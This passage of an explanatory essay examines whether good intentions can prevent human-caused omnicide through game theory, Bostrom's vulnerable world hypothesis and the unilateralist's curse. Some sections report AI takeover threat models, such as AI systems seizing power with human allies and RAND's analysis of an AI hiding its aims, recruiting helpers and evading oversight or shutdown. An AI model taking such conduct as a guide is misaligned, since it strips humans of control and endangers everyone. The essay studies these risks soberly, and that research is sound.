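# Are Good Intentions Enough to Prevent Human-Caused Omnicide?

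## What "omnicide", "good intentions" and "sufficient" mean

Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans by human action, whether intended or not. The word comes from the nuclear arms race of the 1950s, and writers have since applied it to climate change and artificial intelligence. Hardly anybody wants it to happen. The philosopher John Somerville, who popularized the word in the 1980s, asked whether anyone would argue that omnicide was patriotic, profitable or in the national interest, and thought the answer was obviously no. His question appears in Merriam-Webster's entry for *omnicide*.

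People often bring about together what none of them wanted, so humanity could destroy itself even if nearly everyone wants it to survive. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the historian E. P. Thompson returned to a passage written twenty-one years earlier about how a third world war could break out as "something that no one willed". Whether good intentions are enough therefore depends on how good they are, how many people hold them, and what "enough" means.

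### The word and its neighbors

The 1986 Los Angeles Times profile *Octogenarian Coined ‘Omnicide’ During Lifelong Push for Peace* credits Somerville with inventing the word. He may well have arrived at it on his own, but he was not the first. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres, 2023) traces it to the theater critic Kenneth Tynan, who wrote in The New Yorker in 1959 that the world was equipped for a new crime and that omnicide, "the murder of everyone", would be a good name for it. Merriam-Webster also dates the first known use to 1959.

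The date fits the history, since according to Torres, almost nobody connected the atomic bombs of 1945 with human extinction. Bertrand Russell expected an atomic war to leave small farming communities living as people had in the Dark Ages. Opinion changed after March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The yield was about fifteen megatons, compared with the six or so that physicists had predicted, and monitors detected traces of the fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and Europe. That December, Russell told a BBC audience that a war with such bombs would quite likely end the human race.

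Somerville told the Los Angeles Times that a conflict that killed everyone needed a name other than "war", because what people had always called war left most of the human race alive and usually left a winner. He defined omnicide as "the annihilation of all human beings by some human beings", whether or not they meant to do it. Tynan's word "murder" implies intent, and the legal paper *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* also restricts omnicide to the intentional destruction of humanity. Somerville's broader definition suits the present question better. If omnicide had to be intentional, a world without murderous intentions would be safe from it by definition, even if people could still kill everyone unintentionally.

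Genocide differs from omnicide in its victims and in the state of mind it requires. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and an act counts as genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy such a group, or part of it, "as such". A war over territory that killed everyone as a by-product might involve no such intent. *Endangering Humanity* proposes a crime closer to omnicide, called "postericide", which is systematic conduct, intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about near extinction. Because the definition includes recklessness, a person could commit postericide without wanting the harm.

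Extinction can happen without human action, for example through an asteroid impact, while omnicide is caused by humans. Extinction also leaves no survivors, while omnicide may leave a few. In a famous comparison recounted in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Both wars count as omnicide, but Parfit thought the difference between them was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all future generations from existing.

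An existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's long-term potential. This also overlaps with omnicide but is not the same. A permanent world tyranny could destroy that potential while killing few people, and 80 million survivors of a disaster might eventually rebuild. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the campaign for nuclear disarmament as perhaps the first social movement concerned with existential risk, although its members spoke only of nuclear war. A "global catastrophe" can be much less severe. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, reports one threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

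### Whose intent to kill

Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, sort omnicides by intent in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first question in their decision tree is whether any intent to kill lay behind the deaths. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, they classify it by who held that intent: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or an AI system itself. These five categories cover every case but can overlap, so the authors put each scenario into the first category on the list that fits it.

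They illustrate each category with a story, which they present as a possibility, not a forecast. In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, solar panels become more profitable than farmland, and most people starve. In the case of states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a border, and each response triggers a larger one until almost everybody is dead. In the institutional case, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and reserves a vaccine for its own staff as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. In the case of individuals, terrorists rehearse the destruction of humanity in simulated worlds. In the last story, AI systems take over with the help of human allies and later harvest the survivors for materials. This still begins with human action, because people built and released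 those systems.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as "intentional" if someone meant to kill part of the population and this led to the death of almost everyone. They compare this with transferred intent in criminal law, under which a murderer who kills bystanders along with the victim has murdered the bystanders too. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it means that an "intentional" omnicide may be one that nobody wanted. The governments in the drone story wanted to defend their borders, and the company wanted to negotiate. Among the human culprits in the five stories, only the terrorists wanted everyone dead. People who sincerely want humanity to survive could therefore cause four of the five disasters, including two that involve a human intent to kill.

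### Grades of intention, and two senses of "sufficient"

Good intentions toward humanity's survival come in at least three grades. The weakest is *aversion*: a person prefers, other things equal, that omnicide not happen. Someone with *costly aversion* will give up something substantial to lower the risk, such as money, an election, a military advantage or a lead over a competitor. The strongest is *benevolence*, which means aiming only at what is best for everyone. A benevolent person can still have poor judgment, as when a scientist is wrong about what an experiment will do.

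Almost everyone is averse to omnicide, and much of the comfort people take from good intentions seems to come from treating that aversion as a willingness to make sacrifices to prevent it. Schell (1982), writing on the nuclear peril, was struck that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence and did nothing about it. He saw this as a failure of self-interest as much as of concern for others. That judgment is debatable, since many of those people had no obvious way to act. Still, a preference for which people never sacrifice anything will not restrain a government that sees an advantage in a new weapon.

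It also matters whether one party, most parties or all of them have good intentions. If a single party can cause omnicide alone, good intentions among most parties are not enough, because any of the others could still do it. The easiest claim to defend is that one party's aversion to omnicide does not keep humanity safe, which almost no one would dispute, and the hardest is that humanity would be in danger even if every party were benevolent.

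"Sufficient" can mean that good intentions guarantee survival, or that they make it very likely. Nothing guarantees survival, so the first claim is easy to refute. It is worth refuting only because people do infer "it cannot happen" from "nobody wants it". The serious question is how likely good intentions make survival, and the answer depends heavily on the length of time. A 99.9 percent chance of surviving each year amounts to about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years.

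### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how people can reach an outcome that all of them dislike. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a weapon that carries some risk of omnicide. To build it is to defect; to leave it alone is to hold back, which is a form of restraint. In the tables, A's payoff comes first, B's second, and higher numbers are better. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

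| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by holding back. Defecting is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to B, so both build the weapon and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This result is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

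The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, describes countries that have no wish to get ahead of each other:

| | B holds back | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to hold back if B does, and to defect if B defects, so neither choice is dominant. Both holding back and both defecting are equilibria. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Both games are coordination problems in the broad sense that each party's best result depends on the others' choices, and all of them can end up with an outcome none of them wanted.

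The payoffs already include both countries' aversion to the risk that comes with two arsenals, which is one reason mutual defection scores below mutual restraint, but in the prisoner's dilemma they build anyway. If both countries are benevolent, each adds the other's payoff to its own. The totals in the prisoner's dilemma are then 6 if both hold back, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does, so holding back becomes dominant and the problem disappears. In the assurance game, the totals are 8 if both hold back, 3 if only one does and 4 if neither does. A benevolent country that expects the other to defect will still defect, because lone restraint gives the worst total. Good intentions can therefore remove the temptation to exploit the other's restraint without giving either country confidence that the other will hold back.

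### The argument in steps

The case that good intentions do not suffice can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Several parties can cause omnicide, or will be able to.
2. One party's restraint leaves the others' capability in place.
3. Over time some party will act, from malice, error, fear or gain, unless something besides its intentions prevents it.
4. Good intentions therefore do not suffice for humanity's survival.

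In a hypothetical case that combines the premises, ten parties can each cause omnicide, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten get through a century without doing so is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If one of them permanently gives up its capability, the chance rises to 0.999 to the power of 900, or about 41 percent. The risk of omnicide over the century therefore falls only from about 63 percent to about 59 percent.

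In the same calculation, the chance of survival approaches zero as the period gets longer. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, claimed to have a proof that a third world war was inevitable, and not merely possible, if people persisted in their old way of thinking. But disaster is not certain, even in the long run, if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, humanity would have a better than 80 percent chance of never suffering the disaster. Premise 3 therefore includes a prediction that intentions alone will not bring the risk down fast enough.

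In *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, Jeffrey Ladish (2020) makes a closely related argument with a bolder conclusion. The argument starts from an image used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the same danger. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Fear of rivals keeps people drawing. Physicists built the atomic bomb because Nazi Germany might build one first, and many of them went on to work on the hydrogen bomb because they feared another rival. The Soviet Union produced anthrax, plague and smallpox in quantity because it suspected the United States might be doing the same, though as far as Ladish knows the United States had no program of comparable size. Even without a rival in sight, profit, prestige and altruism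 keep people inventing. Persuading 90 percent of inventors to avoid dangerous research is not enough, because those who think the risk is small will go ahead, without any ill will.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that "will" was far too strong. Ladish replied that he was assuming continued progress in fields such as computing and biotechnology. He could imagine the next 100 to 500 years passing without a black ball, but would be surprised if the next 1,000 to 100,000 did. Hanson answered that Ladish was assuming much more than progress, because his claim required some single discovery to be fatal, which Hanson said was out of line with all experience of technology. Ladish granted the point about technology and pointed instead to evolution, in which new forms of life have displaced old ones.

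The historical record favors Hanson's side of this exchange, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, as one reader of the essay noted, a civilization that had drawn a black ball would not be around to discuss it. Another reader doubted that the coordination Ladish called for would help, since the treaties and alliances of 1914 had arguably helped cause a world war. Ladish conceded that such coordination had no precedent and might not be possible. He also did not think it would be enough, because a black ball could still be drawn by accident.

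The four-step argument does not need Ladish's "will". It is enough that some party *might* act to show that good intentions do not guarantee survival. There must be a substantial chance that one will act, over whatever period is in question, to show that good intentions do not make survival very likely. Hanson's objection counts against premise 3 as worded, but not against these weaker versions.

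### The case that self-preservation is enough

An opposing view holds that self-preservation is enough to prevent omnicide. Somerville liked to tell of a Soviet delegate who remarked to the American diplomat Averell Harriman that each side could wipe out the other, and that "the only sane thing is for neither one of us to start". On this view, the parties don't have to be benevolent or trust each other's good will, as long as each wants to live and knows what the weapons would do. No sane actor gains from its own death, so each has enough reason to restrain itself and will never use the capability it keeps. Somerville, who told the Los Angeles Times that he trusted no government, including his own, thought Washington could believe Soviet offers to disarm because the Russians had an interest in not being annihilated.

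The payoff tables give the view some support. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each country gets 2 when both defect, which is poor but better than the 1 it gets for holding back alone. If mutual defection meant certain death, the 2 would become 0, and a country that expected the other to defect would do better to hold back. Defection would no longer be dominant, and the game would become chicken, in which each side wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Torres reports that Russell saw the Cold War this way and feared that each side would race on, believing that flinching meant losing. The record so far favors the more hopeful reading, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

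But self-preservation protects humanity only under certain conditions. The actor must be sane and know the danger. It must also expect to be among the dead, which the robotics company with its private vaccine did not. The disaster must result from a decision, not a chain of automatic responses. And death must be close to certain, because sane people regularly accept small risks to their lives when they have something to gain. Somerville, who wrote a play and an article, *War, omnicide and sanity* (1989), about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, did not rely on sanity. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

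The premise that several parties can cause omnicide depends on who has the means, and it is open to serious doubt. Torres points out that recent studies do not predict that even an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, and suspects that fears about AI are overblown too. The premise would also have to be broadened to cover disasters to which millions contribute a little and which no party could cause alone. The premise that one party's restraint leaves the others' capability in place is harder to defend when AI developers promise to hold back, or when one party's restraint changes what the others do.

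Most of the dispute is over premise 3, that some party will eventually act. Malice is the simplest reason a party might act, and it requires the fewest people. Well-meaning people can also err, by misjudging a danger or failing to act together on a shared aim. Fear can make two peaceful states arm against each other, and the prospect of gain can draw rivals into a race that could kill them all. The nuclear record since 1945 is the longest test of the premise so far. Institutions are the main candidates for the "something besides its intentions" that, in the premise's last clause, might keep a party from acting.

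## Who could destroy humanity, and who would want to

Deliberate omnicide requires a weapon that can kill nearly everyone and someone willing to use it. Researchers who have recently assessed the risk mostly doubt that anyone has such a weapon today, but they are much less sure about the coming century. The argument that malice could end humanity therefore depends largely on what weapons people may learn to build.

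### Whether anyone has the means

Humans are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge writes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. He considers that "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once.

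Nuclear war probably would not cause omnicide. The greatest danger is famine, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect less soot and milder effects. Five billion is roughly 60 percent of humanity, which is less than "almost all". ÓhÉigeartaigh worries more that a nuclear war would leave the survivors unable to deal with the next threat.

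He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone. Engineered diseases are harder to dismiss. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) judged the chance that one would cause extinction "extremely low" but did not rule it out, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. Falling costs and easier techniques may also allow small groups to make such weapons. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to work toward "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built as mirror images of natural life, because they feared the bacteria could spread widely and cause lethal infections.

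The most detailed skeptical study of artificial intelligence as an extinction threat comes from RAND, an American research organization. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that it could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched every warhead in the world. They considered pandemics a plausible threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They found that ordinary climate change would not be enough, but that secretly mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

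Vermeer's team thought that none of these scenarios could come about by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

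RAND's threshold was the death of every person, which makes its findings less reassuring about omnicide. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The deaths of the other eight billion would still be omnicide. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, raises a different objection, that once people had lost control of an AI, it could take as long as necessary to find the survivors. That is a fair answer to the point about isolated communities, but it assumes the loss of control, which is the step that skeptics doubt most.

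According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. But Axios also cites recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, so this finding could go out of date.

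Estimates of the risk over the whole century are much higher than these findings about present means might suggest. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in six, with unaligned AI contributing one in ten. In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophes gave a 19 percent chance of extinction before 2100. In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Humanity's long survival suggests that natural causes pose a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who reports all these figures in *Extinction of the human species*, warns that the estimates for man-made risks involve guesswork. Their rough agreement is also weak evidence, since the experts may share assumptions.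 He suspects that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies that don't exist yet.

### Who would want everyone dead

Torres sorts the people who might attempt omnicide by their reasons. Some are religious believers who think the world must end so that a better one can begin. Some are radical environmentalists who want to rid the planet of people. Others are moved by a moral argument, for example that nothing matters as much as suffering and only the end of life would end it. Others have a personal hatred of humanity, as some rampage killers have had.

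Many of these people would say their intentions were good. Someone who wants to end all suffering by ending all life may sincerely want what is best for everyone, yet have no aversion to omnicide. Good intentions therefore protect against omnicide only in people who also think humanity's survival is good, as nearly everyone does.

The best-documented group with such an aim is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the cult wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out several local attacks with nerve agents, but it came nowhere near its larger aim. Self-preservation gave its members no reason to hold back, because they expected to survive.

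Aum shows that an organized group can want to kill everyone and spend years acting on that wish, but there seems to be no reliable count of people who share it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that punishment would not deter them. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. This group is defined more loosely than Torres's, since someone who would blow up a city for revenge may not want to kill everyone.

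### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
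2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Killing 15 percent would be more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza, as a share of population, but it is far from omnicide. So the hypothesis could be true even if no one could kill everybody. Bostrom regards it as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

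Bostrom describes several ways a world could be vulnerable, and the one that depends on malice is "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

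Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery independently. However good Szilard's intentions were, any science student could eventually have built a bomb, and Bostrom expects that many cities would then have been destroyed by a small number of their inhabitants.

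A world has this kind of vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more harm one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still make devastation likely. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could build something in a year that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. When each attack destroys only one city, devastating civilization takes hundreds of attackers, but they need not cooperate or even know of one another.

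Bostrom's other types of vulnerability do not require malice. In "safe first strike", governments have strong incentives to attack before a rival does, and in "worse global warming", millions of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons.

### Many people with a small chance each

Suppose that *n* people are each able to cause omnicide alone, and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. As in the earlier case of ten parties, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

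1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a million people are capable and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. Now suppose that moral education, medical care or better politics makes each of these people half as likely to act. The risk falls to 39 percent. With ten million capable people, the same improvement has almost no effect:

| Capable people | Expected attempts a year | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with the motive halved |
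|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The risk depends almost entirely on the expected number of attempts, which is *n* times *p*. Halving the motive halves the risk when that number is small, but when it is large, several expected attempts remain and one would be enough. More time has the same effect as more people. With a million capable people, the risk over ten years is again 99.995 percent, or 99.3 percent with the motive halved. Halving the motive does delay the first attempt, raising the average wait from about one year to about two.

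These figures already account for everyone else's good intentions. In the third row, at least 999,999 out of every million capable people do nothing wrong in a given year, and the risk is still 63 percent. The people in the table also don't have to be heads of government, and one state can have several of them. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, as Bostrom notes, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch.

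### What halving the motive would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Some rows of the table show a much larger reduction because each row is calculated for a fixed number of capable people and a weapon so powerful that one attacker is enough. Nobody yet knows how powerful the weapons will be, so Bostrom averages over the possibilities.

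He considers a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He suggests it may be roughly equally likely that such a person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. If so, the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, in which each tenfold range is equally likely.

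One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If all of them could use the weapon, they would devastate civilization whenever the number of attackers needed was 8,000 or fewer. Reducing them to 4,000 would prevent this only if the number needed was between 4,000 and 8,000. On the logarithmic scale, that range covers only 0.3 of a tenfold step, while the full range from 1 to 8,000 covers about 3.9. Halving the residual would therefore remove 0.3/3.9 of the risk, or about 8 percent, which is within Bostrom's range.

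The result depends on the even spread. Halving the residual would help much more if most dangerous technologies required several thousand separate attackers. If most required only one, halving it would hardly help, and the residual would have to be eliminated, which Bostrom thinks may be completely infeasible.

Bostrom sees one situation in which motives matter more. A new technology may at first require special equipment and training, so that for several years only people in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening job applicants there more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk. During those years, the world would be in one of the upper rows of the table. He would use the time to put more lasting protection in place, mainly through surveillance and global governance.

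### Whether the chances are independent

The formula assumes that people decide independently. But the same ideology or crisis can push many people toward violence at once, and attackers imitate each other. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and that in the tenth each of a million people has a ten-in-a-million chance of acting. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but the average yearly risk drops from 63 percent to about 10 percent, because the attempts bunch together in a few bad years. Over a century, however, the risk would still exceed 99.99 percent.

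Bostrom expects that after the first attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, the idea would become familiar and others would copy it. But he also expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for drastic countermeasures. Neither imitation nor countermeasures would matter if the first attack killed everyone.

### Whether skill and motive meet

A more hopeful objection is that *p* in the formula is the chance that a *capable* person will act, which may be much lower than the chance for people in general. If the million people who could build the weapon were a hundred times less likely than others to want to use it, the yearly risk would be 1 percent instead of 63 percent. That would still add up to about 63 percent over a century, but it would leave far more time to find a defense.

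Aum partly supports this objection, because the cult had the motive and, as Bostrom describes it, considerable resources, but could not turn them into a powerful enough weapon. However, it did carry out attacks with nerve agents, so the skill needed for chemical terrorism did not screen out people who wanted humanity dead. One group's failure with 1990s technology also does not show how another group would do with better tools.

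"Easy nukes" by definition take little skill to make. As a weapon becomes easier to make, the people who can make it come to resemble the general population, and any protection from the good character of specialists weakens. This objection is therefore stronger now, while mass killing still takes scarce expertise, than it would be in the world that Bostrom fears.

### Whether the residual can shrink

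Bostrom treats the number of omnicidal people as hard to change. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković disagrees in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that experience makes people dangerous and that researchers could study which experiences do so. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of omnicidal people, either by drawing them into a cult of death or by turning its victims against humanity. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

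If Ćirković is right, deradicalization and resistance to totalitarian movements would make everyone safer, and intensive surveillance could backfire, because policing that slid into tyranny would create more of the people it was meant to catch. But a novel is weak evidence about where omnicidal people come from, and Aum developed in a democracy. Ćirković asks for more research and does not claim that the residual could fall to zero. He argues that even a partial reduction would be "immensely helpful" in gaining time, which is consistent with the table.

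His other point could change the calculation more. He suspects that even with a very destructive technology, an attack would probably need some minimum number of people working together. Suppose an attack takes five people who must all want humanity dead, and each comes to that wish independently. Halving the number of willing people would then cut the number of possible teams by a factor of about 32 (2^5). Good intentions would then do much more to prevent an attack, particularly as each additional recruit might refuse or inform the police. But people who share an extreme aim seek each other out and persuade others to join, as members of a cult do. They can also deceive helpers about the purpose of the work. The true benefit would therefore be smaller than a factor of 32, though it could still be far larger than Bostrom's 5 or 10 percent.

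### Whether such a technology exists

These calculations matter only if someone eventually finds a technology that lets a few people kill almost everyone. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the optimistic view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. He now takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously too, and sees a range of possible positions between the two.

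One argument for the friendly view is that if some simple process could destroy the world, it would already have happened naturally. Nielsen thinks this underestimates deliberate research. Natural processes produce combinations at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of them, whereas people who understand a subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and with magnesium dust everywhere under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire and might think one impossible. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Although the example proves nothing about Earth, it shows that a civilization could live safely for a very long time in a world that isn't friendly.

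Ćirković wants researchers to map the possible paths of technology, find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them, rather than wait and see. His reason is that technologies grow out of earlier ones in steps that engineers can trace, whereas Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn makes discovery look largely random. Ćirković admits that the map would be enormously complex, but puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible.

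Even a successful map could help someone who wanted to destroy the world. Nielsen observes that with some technologies, knowing what to look for seems almost enough to bring them about. Szilard faces this problem in the "easy nukes" story, where he cannot warn his colleagues without telling them what he has found. A partial map might still be useful if it led governments to restrict a line of research or build a defense before the danger became widely known. Its makers would have to decide what to publish, and a well-meaning researcher who judged the danger to be small could reveal the secret.

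## Well-meaning people who misjudge the danger

Suppose everyone who could cause a catastrophe is benevolent, and they differ only in what they believe about the consequences of their actions. One of them could still kill everyone by mistake, and the chance of this rises with the number of people who are free to act alone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this tendency in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, because someone could use it to make a weapon. One disagrees, perhaps because publication could also help people develop defenses. He mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

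### How the curse works

In the model behind this example, each of several actors can alone take an action whose true value for the world, *V*\*, none of them knows. Each makes an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error that is independent of the others' and as likely to be positive as negative. Each then acts if their own estimate is above zero, so the action happens whenever the highest estimate is above zero, however low the others are. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so as the group grows, even though the average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

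If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, an actor facing a harmful action correctly holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*). By the same arithmetic as for malicious attackers, the chance that at least one of *N* actors wrongly goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes wrong only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time.

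| Actors able to act alone | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

None of the actors in this table is selfish, reckless or biased toward action. If the true value were +1, all five would hold back and miss a good opportunity only about once in 10,000 times.

The result depends on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If the true value were −3 and the errors stayed the same, five actors would go wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Benevolent people could still cause omnicide by accident, even though it is far worse than an ordinary policy mistake. They agree about how bad it would be but disagree about whether a particular action would cause it. If one scientist puts that chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment. When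 the stakes are this high, a small difference in the estimated probability makes a very large difference in the estimated value.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples, one of which is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

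The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a harder decision. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger the reaction, and realized that this could allow an enormously powerful bomb. At first he resolved to tell no one, and others who made the same discovery may have done likewise. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit that disclosure with setting off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after coming to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

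The curse also works in reverse when any one party can *block* an action. If a disarmament treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic government decides the outcome. That government could block the treaty because it sincerely thought it dangerous, even if every other government correctly judged that it would make the world safer.

### The principle of conformity

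Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good and could take or block an action alone. Under this principle, they should reduce their likelihood of doing so enough that the group as a whole can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. The paper describes three models for achieving this.

In the *collective deliberation* model, the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is often impractical because they may not know who the other actors are. In the HIV example, sharing the information with everyone who might make the same discovery is the dangerous act. People can also still disagree after hearing the same facts.

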